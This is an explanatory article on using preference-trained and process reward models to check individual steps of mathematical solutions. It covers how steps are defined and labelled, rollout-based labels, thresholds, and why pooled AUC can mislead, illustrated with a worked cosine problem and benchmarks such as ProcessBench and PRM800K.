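# Reward models as verifiers of intermediate steps in mathematical problem solving

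## Reward models and the checking of solution steps

A reward model is a neural network that takes a text as input and returns a number, higher for better text. Developers of large language models, which write text one small piece (a token) at a time, use reward models to pick the best of several answers and to guide further training. In mathematics, researchers also use them as verifiers, to help judge whether a solution, or a single step of it, is right. Many reward models learn from comparisons. A person or a program marks one of two answers as better, and training pushes the score of the better answer above the score of the worse one. Scores learned this way may not reveal a wrong line in the middle of a solution.

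### A solution and its steps

Language models usually write out their working before they give an answer, which helps them answer correctly. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model of 6 billion parameters to give only the final answer, and its success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Written working can also be checked.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,400 model-written solutions in which human experts marked the earliest error, if there was one. One of the problems asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, answered in five steps, which the benchmark numbers from 0. Step 0 states that cosine repeats every 360°. Step 1 subtracts 360 from 568 and correctly concludes that cos 568° = cos 208°. To bring 208 into the permitted range, step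 2 uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which gives cos(−28°). Step 3 rewrites this as cos 28°, because changing the sign of an angle doesn't change its cosine, and step 4 gives the answer n = 28.

The rule in step 2 is false. Reflecting an angle about 90° flips the sign of its cosine, so the true identity is cos θ = −cos(180° − θ). Numerically, cos 208° is about −0.88, while cos 28° is about +0.88. The identity cos θ = cos(360° − θ) would have worked and gives the right answer, 152.

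A solution starts out as one run of text, and somebody has to decide where each step ends, even when the steps look as natural as the five here. According to *PDCR* (2026), a paper on step rewards for reasoning about images, the most common rule is to start a new step after every line break or full stop. Zheng and colleagues first split solutions at double line breaks, but the twelve models that wrote the solutions used these breaks very differently. Some produced many short fragments that made no complete point, while others put several inferences into one long paragraph. So the researchers deleted all the breaks and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones. That model also altered the wording in under 0.5% of cases, and the researchers discarded any solution whose final answer changed.

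Other researchers divide solutions into steps by content. *StepWiser* (2025) gives a language model written rules that each chunk should serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation or completing one calculation, and that a new chunk should begin when the purpose changes. *TRACES* (2026), which sorts reasoning steps by type to stop a model early, lists four families of methods and reports no consensus on what a step is. The choice of method can change the share of steps counted as invalid. Step 2 of the cosine solution begins with a harmless reminder of the range of n and then states the false identity. If the reminder were a separate step, the same text would have one invalid step in six instead of one in five.

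### Reward models and preference pairs

The usual way to build a reward model is to add to a language model a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a single number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The reward model is often trained on preference pairs, each made up of two solutions or two steps for the same problem, with one marked as better. In mathematics, this mark can be based on correctness instead of personal preference, because one solution can be correct and the other incorrect.

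The cosine problem can provide pairs of whole solutions or pairs of steps. A pair of whole solutions could consist of the solution above and another that ends in 152, with the second marked as better, but that label would not identify step 2. A pair of steps is more specific. Both candidates follow the same prefix, which is the problem together with the solution up to a given point, here the end of step 1. One candidate applies cos(180° − θ), and the other, which is preferred, applies cos(360° − θ).

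A reward model trained on pairs can usually still score one text at a time. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish such "pointwise" models from "pairwise" ones, which take two responses as input and return only the winner, so they cannot score a single step on its own.

An outcome reward model scores a complete solution, while a process reward model scores each step in the context of the text before it. The textbook reserves "outcome reward model" mainly for models that learn to predict whether the final answer is correct. Liu and colleagues also include models that learn from preferences between complete answers, and this wider sense is more convenient here. "Process reward model" also has two meanings. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the score to mean the correctness of the step, but notes that other authors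 use it to mean the chance that the solution will still succeed. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) insist on distinguishing the two and call a model of future success a value model. The two can differ because a strong solver might recover from a bad step and a weak one might make mistakes after a good prefix.

### From answers to steps, 2021 to 2023

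Early verifiers for word problems were trained on labels for whole solutions. Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps each. For every training problem, they sampled 100 solutions from a language model, labelled each one correct or incorrect only by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. At test time they again sampled 100 solutions and kept the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N. This improved results about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have. The verifier made a prediction after every token, so it already scored unfinished solutions, but its training labels did not mark whether individual steps were correct. The researchers acknowledged that a solution counted as correct even if it reached the right number through flawed reasoning.

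A year later, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, labeled the steps themselves. They quote a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step. A man changes his face mask twice per outing and goes out three times a day, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model computed 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the right answer, 12. To catch such cases, human annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 model solutions. The researchers trained one reward model on these marks and another on final answers, then used each to select among 96 sampled solutions.

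Final-answer error was only slightly lower with step labels (14.1%) than with answer labels (14.8%). Among solutions with correct answers, 3.5% and 4.4% respectively contained a bad step, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. More surprisingly, the reward model trained on answer labels agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer labels only 77% of the time. Recognising sound steps seems to have been easier for it than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that this could be peculiar to their domain, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The later ProcessBench annotations support this warning, because they show that a correct answer to a hard problem is poor evidence that the steps are sound. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, but 51.8% did on Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level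 problems.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 human judgements of single steps from 75,000 solutions, each marked positive, negative or neutral. They had first trained the solution-writing model to put each step on its own line, which removed the problem of dividing solutions into steps. With best-of-N selection, their process reward model solved 78.2% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, a set of competition problems, and clearly beat the outcome reward model at every N. On recent school and competition exams, the process reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model 63.8%.

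The two large models had learned from different solutions, so that result alone could not show that step labels made the difference. A smaller experiment therefore varied only the form of supervision, and step labels again gave better results. The paper's explanation is that a model told only that its final answer is wrong must work out where the error occurred, while a step label identifies the place. Neither experiment used preference pairs, and the PRM800K model learned from a separate label on each step.

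Human labels are expensive, so much of the work since then has looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes the line of work that includes Math-Shepherd, a method that judges a step by how often sampled continuations from it (rollouts) reach the correct answer. *LeanPRM* takes step labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and uses them to train a verifier that needs only ordinary prose as input.

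### From a score to a verdict

A process reward model does not declare a step wrong. It returns a step score, and a user turns the score into a verdict by choosing a threshold and treating every step below it as invalid. The scores in the following table are invented for illustration. The labelling rule is that a step is invalid if it contains an error itself, so steps 3 and 4 count as valid, being sound inferences from a false line. (ProcessBench leaves such later steps unlabelled, and other rules would condemn them.)

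| Step | Content | Status | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360° | valid | 0.96 |
| 1 | cos 568° = cos 208° | valid | 0.58 |
| 2 | cos 208° = cos(180° − 208°) = cos(−28°) | invalid | 0.41 |
| 3 | cos(−28°) = cos 28° | valid | 0.90 |
| 4 | n = 28 | valid | 0.37 |

With a threshold of 0.5, steps 2 and 4 count as invalid. The low score for step 4 is invented but realistic. Zhang and colleagues found that existing process reward models often give their lowest score to the step with the final answer, which suggests that they partly grade the outcome.

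The aim of checking steps is to find errors, so "positive" means a step flagged as invalid, not a good step. Each verdict has four possible outcomes. An invalid step that scores below the threshold is a true positive, or hit, and one that passes is a false negative, or miss. A valid step that scores below the threshold is a false positive, or false alarm, and one that passes is a true negative.

Precision and recall summarise these counts. Precision is the share of steps declared invalid that really are invalid; low precision means a user wastes time on false alarms. Recall is the share of invalid steps that the verifier catches. For the five scores above, three thresholds give the following results.

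| Threshold | Steps declared invalid | Hits | False alarms | Misses | True negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |

Recall on a single solution with one invalid step can only be 0 or 1, so in practice researchers pool the steps of many solutions. Still, this example shows two ways a verifier can fail. The first is that the scores can be in the wrong order. Step 4 is valid but scores lower than the invalid step 2, so any threshold that catches step 2 also rejects step 4. The second is that the threshold can be badly placed even when the order is right. If step 4 had scored 0.70, any threshold between 0.41 and 0.58 would classify every step correctly, but a threshold of 0.4 would miss step 2 and a threshold of 0.6 would reject a valid step.

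For two process reward models that return only scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the GSM8K part of their benchmark and used it on the harder parts as well. This requires labelled solutions and relies on a score meaning the same thing on an Olympiad problem as on a grade-school one. Uesato and colleagues avoided that assumption when they let their system abstain on whole solutions, because they fixed the share of questions to skip. Skipping the 30% with the lowest-scoring solutions cut final-answer error from 14.1% to 2.7%. Such a quota depends only on the order of the scores, but applying it to single steps would require knowing beforehand how many are wrong.

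A language model that writes out a critique doesn't need a threshold. Zheng and colleagues asked one such model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to check the cosine solution. It tested the suspicious identity on an angle of 30°, found that the cosines of 30° and 150° have opposite signs, and identified step 2 as the earliest error.

The main difficulty in using reward models trained on preference pairs as verifiers is setting a threshold, because the models learn to rank responses and verification requires a yes or no on a single step. The training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding a constant to every score changes none of the model's preferences, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. Adding 0.6 to the five scores above leaves every comparison unchanged, but at a threshold of 0.5 no step is classed as invalid any more. Both members of a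 pair also belong to the same problem, so the constant may differ between problems, and a threshold that suits a question about cosines may be useless for one about face masks. A trained model's scores may happen to be comparable across problems, but training on comparisons does not ensure this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that the score is not a probability of correctness either, and that obtaining one requires fitting a separate calibration layer to convert scores into probabilities.

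## What makes a step invalid

To check a reward model's verdicts, researchers need steps labeled valid or invalid, and those labels depend on the rule that defines an invalid step. Published rules mix three standards: whether the step contains an error, whether it helps solve the problem, and how likely the solution is to reach the correct answer from there.

### Correct, helpful or promising

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) uses "validity" for the absence of errors and "utility" for a step's contribution to the correct answer. The survey finds that some papers define utility as progress along a correct solution, and others as the probability of reaching the correct answer from that step on. This probability is the prefix value, or more generally the expected final reward when a given model continues from a prefix.

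The survey's example is a game in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, here 4, 5, 6 and 7. One solution is 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. Starting with 4 + 5 = 9 is valid because the arithmetic is correct, but it makes no progress because no combination of 9, 6 and 7 gives 24. The prefix value of that step is zero unless the player takes it back.

Four steps from the problems in the previous section are harder to classify. In the cosine problem, cos 568° equals cos 208°, and the right answer is 152.

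| Step | Contains an error? | Helps? | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "n must lie between 0 and 180", repeated from the problem | No | No | Unchanged |
| cos 208° = cos 152°, with no reason given | Depends on the rule | Yes | High |
| cos(−28°) = cos 28°, after the false identity | Depends on the rule | No | Low |
| "There are 2 days in a day", in the face-mask problem | Yes | Only by accident | High |

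The differences between the standards matter for preference pairs because a comparison can use any of them. The repeated range and the identity cos θ = cos(360° − θ) are both true, but anyone choosing between them would prefer the identity. The worse step in a pair is therefore not always invalid.

### True steps that add nothing

PRM800K, the large set of human step labels from 2023, marks steps as positive, negative or neutral. Lightman and colleagues define these labels slightly differently in the main text and the appendix of their paper. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, for instance because it is technically valid but a poor suggestion. The appendix is stricter, requiring a neutral step to be correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, and a positive step to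 also make progress. All other steps are negative, so a correct calculation that a reader can't easily check gets the same label as a false one.

The neutral label let the researchers decide later whether to count neutral steps as good or bad. That decision matters a great deal when judging a single step, but it hardly mattered when choosing among whole solutions. Their 78.2% result on MATH counted neutral steps as positive, and counting them as negative lowered it only to 77.4%.

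Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, keep correctness and usefulness apart. Their system, ReasonEval, learns from PRM800K to give each step three probabilities, one per label, which add up to 1. It then computes two scores:

- validity score = p(positive) + p(neutral)
- redundancy score = p(neutral)

Suppose the repeated range gets probabilities of 0.15 for positive, 0.75 for neutral and 0.10 for negative. Its validity score is 0.90 and its redundancy score is 0.75, so the step is probably true but probably unnecessary. A system that used only the positive probability would score the step 0.15 and, with a threshold of 0.5, reject a true statement. ReasonEval scores a whole solution by the lowest validity score and the highest redundancy score among its steps, so one bad step is enough to give the solution a bad score.

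The formula is the right one for finding errors, but it can't correct for problems in the labels. Xia and colleagues define a negative step as an incorrect one, while PRM800K's labellers also had to mark correct steps as negative if they were unreasonable or hard to check. A low validity score may therefore mean that a step is badly explained, even though it is correct.

Usefulness has more than one definition. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025), a process reward model for several subjects, allow the top grade for a sensible attempt that turns out to lead in the wrong direction. A judge following them could give 4 + 5 = 9 the top grade as a reasonable attempt, even though its prefix value is close to zero.

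### True claims without a reason

ProcessBench asks annotators for errors only, and Zheng and colleagues list four types:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption
- conceptual errors, which misunderstand an idea or the problem itself
- completeness errors, which leave out a condition, constraint or justification that the solution needs

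The list is not exhaustive, and annotators could also rely on their own expertise. A missing justification makes a step invalid only if it affects the validity of the solution. The unjustified claim that cos 208° = cos 152° would probably be accepted, because any reader who knows the cosine function can supply the reason.

*HARD2VERIFY* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a stricter benchmark, for which experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent competition problems, most of which require a proof. A step gets credit only if it states and applies its supporting results correctly, and "X follows from Y" gets none if the solution hasn't established Y. This standard suits proof problems, where the reasoning is most of what a solution must provide. *VersaPRM* rejects some correct steps for a different reason, marking a step as bad if it takes extensive effort to check.

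*LeanPRM* gives an example of how much these rules can differ. The task is to show that among any 1,985 distinct natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, some four have a product that is a perfect fourth power. Nine primes are below 26, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of odd and even exponents. One step is the claim that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. The claim is true, because whenever more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a pattern and can form the next pair. The step includes a sketch of this argument. But its formal version failed in Lean, the proof checker used to label the dataset, and the step was labeled an "unjustified assumption". Three of the five other models that checked the proof accepted every step.

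The "unjustified assumption" label may be too harsh, and other labels probably are too. When the researchers asked another model, Claude Opus 5, to review 30 steps with this label, it judged 13 of them correct and justified. The researchers attributed most of these cases to sound steps whose Lean code failed for purely formal reasons. A mechanical checker is exact about formal code, but someone still has to decide whether its verdict applies to the step as written in prose.

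Human experts also disagree about which steps are invalid, even when they have reference solutions. Zheng and colleagues had up to five annotators check each solution and discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators gave the same answer. Among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the flawless GSM8K solutions and 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

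### Steps that follow from an error

Suppose a solution computes x = 2 when the right value is 3, then correctly doubles it to get 4. Zheng and colleagues use a case like this to explain that ProcessBench labels nothing after the first error because a later step can follow from its premises and still belong to a failed solution. PRM800K's labellers also stopped at the first negative step in the main phase of the project. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) deletes everything after the first wrong step, to avoid choosing whether to judge later steps by their local correctness or by their contribution to the final answer.

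Researchers differ on whether a step is invalid when it follows correctly from an earlier mistake. Some school examiners carry errors forward, so a pupil loses marks for the original slip but not for sound work based on it. In their benchmark, Pandit and colleagues reject this practice and count any step that rests on a mistake as incorrect. *AutoPRM* (2024) marks every step after the first significant error as incorrect, and *LeanPRM* has a similar rule. PRMBench, another benchmark of step checking, instead marks only the erroneous steps.

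The two strict rules give different labels when a model corrects its own mistake, as current models often do in long reasoning. If step 3 of the cosine solution had noted that cos 208° is negative and switched to 360° − 208° = 152°, that step would not rest on the mistake, and Pandit and colleagues' rule as worded would not mark it incorrect. *LeanPRM* would still label it incorrect because it comes after the first failure. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) explicitly labels a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, and correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach.

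Grading each criterion separately doesn't fully solve the problem either. The prompt in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) has a model grade each step's mathematics taken alone, its consistency and its efficiency. The step cos(−28°) = cos 28° passes the first test. The consistency test gives grounds both to pass and to fail it, because the test covers agreement with both the previous steps and the established truth, which conflict here.

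The same verifier can thus score perfectly under one rule and poorly under another. A verifier that flags only the false identity in step 2 of the cosine solution has found every invalid step if only the erroneous step counts as invalid, but just one of three if the steps that depend on it count too.

### Right answers from wrong steps

An early definition from 2022, which *AutoPRM* repeats, counted a step as a significant error if its reasoning was incorrect or if it made the correct solution unreachable without a revision. The two conditions often coincide on easy problems, but on harder ones many solutions contain an error and still reach the right answer.

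ProcessBench's experts found errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached the correct answer, 18.8% of those for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The rate rose with problem difficulty for every model that wrote solutions.

These were open models from 2024 and earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems. Xia and colleagues built a test from solutions of this kind. All 159 of its solutions reach the correct answer and 83 contain an error, so a verifier gains nothing by checking the answer. (The researchers assembled this mixture, so 83 in 159 is not an estimate of how often such errors occur.)

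### Labels from rollouts

Rollout labels turn the success rate of sampled continuations into a label for the step. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight continuations per step and derived two kinds of label. If k of the N continuations reach the correct answer, then

- soft label = k / N
- hard label = 1 if k is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two of the eight continuations succeed. The soft label is 2/8 = 0.25 and the hard label is 1, which means "correct".

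Two very different steps could produce this result. One is the false identity in the cosine solution, if the model corrected the wrong sign in two of its continuations. The other is a correct opening to an Olympiad problem that the model can finish only a quarter of the time. The hard label wrongly marks the false identity as valid. The soft label is 0.25 for both steps, so no threshold can separate them. A threshold of 0.5 rejects the correct opening, and a threshold of 0.1 accepts the false identity.

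Both labels estimate the prefix value, and neither is a direct measurement of validity. A larger sample would help with chance but not with this. Chance is a real problem too, since with only eight continuations a result of 2 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate anywhere between about 3% and 65%. The hard label can fail in both directions:

- If an invalid step leaves the model a 25% chance of recovery, at least one of eight continuations succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. The step almost always passes.
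- If a valid step leaves the model a 5% chance of finishing a hard problem, all eight fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The step usually fails.

A stronger model would change both labels even if the step stayed the same. The final-answer check is also weak because a continuation can reach the right number through its own bad reasoning.

Researchers have tried to correct the labels in several ways. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) argues that the "at least one success" rule passes flawed steps that the model later corrects. The paper instead divides the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare problem. A success rate of 25% after a step is then a good sign if the model normally solves the problem 10% of the time (a ratio of 2.5), but a bad sign if it normally solves the problem 95% of the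 time (about 0.26). Another method, used as a baseline in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026), adds a bonus for the change in success rate since the previous step. These corrections account for the difficulty of the problem, but they still measure progress, so a true restatement gets no bonus because it leaves the success rate unchanged.

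A different remedy is to have a language model read the step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives a model the step and a continuation that reached the right answer, and asks whether the step was correct. The model looks for self-corrections in the continuation, and a correction counts against the step only if it fixes a flaw in that step. Zhang and colleagues compared rollout labels with a language model's judgments on 860,000 solutions and kept only the solutions where both methods agreed on the error's location, which left about 40%. The language model was surely wrong in some of the other cases, but so much disagreement makes it hard to treat rollout labels as a cheaper equivalent of human labels. In the same study, a process reward model trained on human labels also located errors better than one trained on a much larger set of rollout labels.

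Pandit and colleagues write that process reward models measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer. This fairly describes models trained on rollouts, but not models trained on PRM800K, which learn from human judgements of the step itself.

### How the rule sets the prevalence

Prevalence is the share of invalid steps among all steps tested, and it can change severalfold for the same solutions when the rule for what counts as invalid changes. In ProcessBench's Omni-MATH part, the published averages are 8.6 steps for the 759 flawed solutions and 7.4 for the 241 flawless ones, which gives roughly 759 × 8.6 + 241 × 7.4 ≈ 8,311 steps. Each flawed solution has exactly one first error, so first errors make up 759/8,311, or about 9%, of all steps, although 76% of the solutions are flawed. The other parts give similar shares.

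| Part of ProcessBench | Flawed solutions | First errors among all steps |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 of 400 (52%) | about 10% |
| MATH | 594 of 1,000 (59%) | about 9% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 of 1,000 (66%) | about 7% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 of 1,000 (76%) | about 9% |

Harder problems have more flawed solutions but also longer ones, and the two effects roughly cancel. The percentages in the middle column also reflect the researchers' choice to include equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so they are not natural error rates.

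How the steps after the first error are labelled makes a much bigger difference to the prevalence of invalid steps. Lee and colleagues count every step from ProcessBench's first error onwards as incorrect, though they acknowledge that this may not match how reasoning works. The effect on prevalence depends on where the first errors fall. Zheng and colleagues report that many first errors in Omni-MATH fall in steps 1 to 5, counting from 0. If the average position is step 3, an assumption made here for illustration, then on average three valid steps come before the error and 5.6 steps per flawed solution count as invalid.

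| Treatment of steps after the first error (Omni-MATH) | Steps tested | Invalid steps | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as valid | 8,311 | 759 | 9% |
| Left out | 4,819 | 759 | 16% |
| Counted as invalid | 8,311 | 4,250 | 51% |

The figure in the last row would be 69% if the average position were step 1, and 33% if it were step 5. Even 33% is more than three times the 9% in the first row. In Pandit and colleagues' benchmark, where errors also carry over to the steps that depend on them, 780 of the 1,860 steps (42%) are invalid. That percentage could reflect many separate mistakes or a few early ones that invalidate many later steps.

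The share of steps labelled correct also depends on which steps are chosen for labelling. In the first phase of PRM800K, 85.1% of solutions ended correctly, but only 58.6% of the labelled steps were correct, because labellers graded several alternative versions of each step. In the second phase, they mostly saw convincing solutions with wrong answers and stopped at the first bad step. Only 13.2% of those solutions ended correctly, but 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct.

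## AUC: how well scores rank valid steps above invalid ones

Preference training does not set a threshold, and the labelling rule can change the prevalence of invalid steps severalfold, so a measure that depends on neither is useful. The usual choice is AUC (often written AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen valid step scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, random scores have about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the scores tend to rank invalid steps above valid ones.

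### Counting pairs

In the cosine solution, the four valid steps have the invented scores 0.96, 0.58, 0.90 and 0.37, and the invalid step has 0.41. The valid step scores higher in three of the four pairs of a valid and an invalid step, and lower in one (0.37 against 0.41), so the AUC is 3/4 = 0.75.

AUC stands for "area under the curve", which is a second way to compute the same number. As a threshold rises from below every score, the verifier flags the lowest-scoring steps first. The curve plots the share of invalid steps flagged so far (the recall) against the share of valid steps flagged so far (the false-alarm rate). In the cosine solution, the verifier first flags step 4, which is valid, so the curve moves a quarter of the way to the right at height 0. The verifier then flags step 2, the invalid one, and the curve rises to height 1, where it stays as the other three valid steps are flagged.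 The curve's height is 0 over the first quarter of the width and 1 over the remaining three quarters, so the area is 0.75.

The two calculations agree because each valid step takes up a strip of equal width on the horizontal axis, and the curve's height over that strip is the share of invalid steps that score lower than that valid step.

If step 4 had also scored 0.41, the tie would count as half a correct pair, and the AUC would be 3.5/4 = 0.875. But Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that some plotting tools treat a tie as a mistake. Those tools would still report 0.75.

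The labels matter as much as the scores. The three ways of treating steps after the first error give three different AUCs for the same five scores:

| Steps after the first error | Valid scores | Invalid scores | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as valid | 0.96, 0.58, 0.90, 0.37 | 0.41 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Left out | 0.96, 0.58 | 0.41 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Counted as invalid | 0.96, 0.58 | 0.41, 0.90, 0.37 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

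Some papers compute AUC from labels that don't concern individual steps. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, then scored solutions cut off at various points. As more of the solution was included, the AUC of the standard preference-trained model varied a good deal, while that of a version with an extra training objective improved steadily. Each label recorded whether the whole solution was correct, so these AUCs measure how well the scores track prefix value, not whether they identify the latest step as valid.

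### What AUC ignores

AUC depends only on the order in which the scores rank the steps, so it doesn't change if you add 0.6 to every score, multiply them all by ten or squeeze them into the range from 0 to 1. This suits preference-trained scores, which have no natural zero. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUC for a similar reason. It compares a model's stated confidence, which is often badly scaled, with the agreement among several sampled answers, which can take only a few values. A measure of calibration would have penalised both for their scales, even if they ranked the answers well.

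AUC doesn't show whether a usable threshold exists or where it lies. A model that gives every valid step 0.51 and every invalid step 0.50 has a perfect AUC, and so does one that gives valid steps 0.99 and invalid steps 0.01.

AUC does not depend on the proportion of valid steps in the test set, because it compares one valid step with one invalid step at a time. Including ten copies of every valid step would give the same AUC. This holds only if the added or removed steps are typical of their class. Adding a thousand trivial restatements of the problem would probably raise the AUC, because they are valid steps that are easy to recognise.

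For the same reason, researchers can balance a test set by sampling without biasing its AUC. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled steps from the PRM800K test data so that valid and invalid steps were equally common. They plotted ROC curves for three reward models and also reported accuracy, which was 80.4% for the process reward model and 64.3% for the outcome reward model. Unlike the curves, precision depends on how common invalid steps are. If the process reward model were right on 80.4% of both valid and invalid steps, its precision in flagging invalid steps would be 80.4% on the balanced sample. Among 1,000 steps of which 90 are invalid, about the prevalence of first errors in ProcessBench, it would flag 72 invalid steps and 178 valid ones, so its precision would fall to 29%.

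AUC also rewards graded scores over plain verdicts. For a verifier that only answers yes or no, the curve has a single corner, and the AUC works out as

AUC = ½ × (share of valid steps accepted + share of invalid steps flagged),

which is also called balanced accuracy. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares a language model's yes-or-no verdicts with the probability the same model gave to "yes". For the model Gemma 3 on GSM8K, the verdict had an AUC of 0.703 and the probability 0.848. For Qwen2.5 the two figures were 0.582 and 0.873. The graded version won in all six comparisons, although both versions came from the same judgement. An AUC table that sets a reward model's scores beside another model's written verdicts is therefore likely to favour the reward model.

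Lee and colleagues found that AUC can be a poor guide to performance at a threshold. They trained process reward models on the same solutions with different step labels and tested them on the MATH part of ProcessBench. The last column gives ProcessBench's main metric, the first-error score, which requires a threshold and credits only the exact position of the first error.

| Step labels used in training | AUC | First-error score |
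|---|---|---|
| Success rate of rollouts | 0.759 | 38.8 |
| Success rate plus a bonus for progress | 0.757 | 43.8 |
| Change in the probability of right and wrong answers | 0.765 | 39.6 |
| Mixture of rollouts and answer probabilities | 0.766 | 40.8 |

The model with the lowest AUC has the highest first-error score, partly because the AUC counts every step after the first error as invalid, while the first-error score ignores those steps.

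### Pooled and within-problem AUC

So far, one constant added to all scores has been harmless. A different constant for each problem, which preference training also allows, is another matter. Take two problems with three steps each:

| | Valid steps | Invalid step | AUC within the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5, 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Problem B | 1, 0 | −1 | 1 |

Within each problem, every valid step scores above the invalid one. Pooling all six steps gives 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of one valid and one invalid step. The four pairs within a problem and the two that compare A's valid steps with B's invalid one are in the right order. The two that compare B's valid steps with A's invalid one are in the wrong order, because B's valid steps score 1 and 0 and A's invalid step scores 3. The pooled AUC is 6/8 = 0.75.

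Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula. If λ is the share of pairs in which both members come from the same problem, then

pooled AUC = λ × within-problem AUC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUC.

In the example, λ is 4/8 and the between-problem AUC is 2/4, so the pooled AUC is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. With more problems, λ shrinks quickly. For 100 problems built like A and B, whose score ranges don't overlap, λ is 1/100 and the pooled AUC falls to 0.505, even though the scores still rank valid steps above invalid ones within every problem.

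In real test sets, almost all pairs of a valid and an invalid step come from different solutions. The Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench has 759 first errors and about 7,550 other steps, which form about 5.7 million pairs if steps after the first error count as valid. Only about 5,800 of these pairs, or 0.1%, contain two steps from the same solution. A pooled AUC on these steps is therefore almost no evidence of whether the scores can pick out the bad step in a given solution.

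Pooling answers from different questions can also inflate a model's AUC. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) imagine two questions with ten answers each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten score 1. One answer to the second is correct, and all ten score 0. The pooled AUC is 0.9, but the AUC within each question is 0.5 because all its answers have the same score. The pooled AUC is high only because the scores separate the easy question from the hard one.

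A high pooled AUC can come from predicting which problems are hard. Earlier studies trained small classifiers, or probes, on a language model's internal states and predicted whether its final answer would be correct with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.95, in some cases after only four tokens. Bulut closely reconstructed one such result and got a pooled AUC of 0.849 after four tokens, but an AUC of 0.496, indistinguishable from chance, when comparing solutions to the same problem. An estimate of problem difficulty that used nothing from the solution reached 0.873 on 192,000 solutions. These results concern whole solutions, but difficulty could also raise a step verifier's pooled AUC, because hard problems may have more invalid steps.

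*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can even reverse the order of two methods, and it reports the plain average over the four parts of its benchmark instead of a pooled figure. Suppose that a second reward model scores the valid steps of problem A at 5 and 2 and the invalid one at 3, and the valid steps of problem B at 5 and 4 and the invalid one at 1. Its AUC is 0.5 within A and 1 within B, and the average of 0.75 is worse than the first model's within-problem average. But its pooled AUC is 7/8, or 0.875, which is better than the first model's 0.75.

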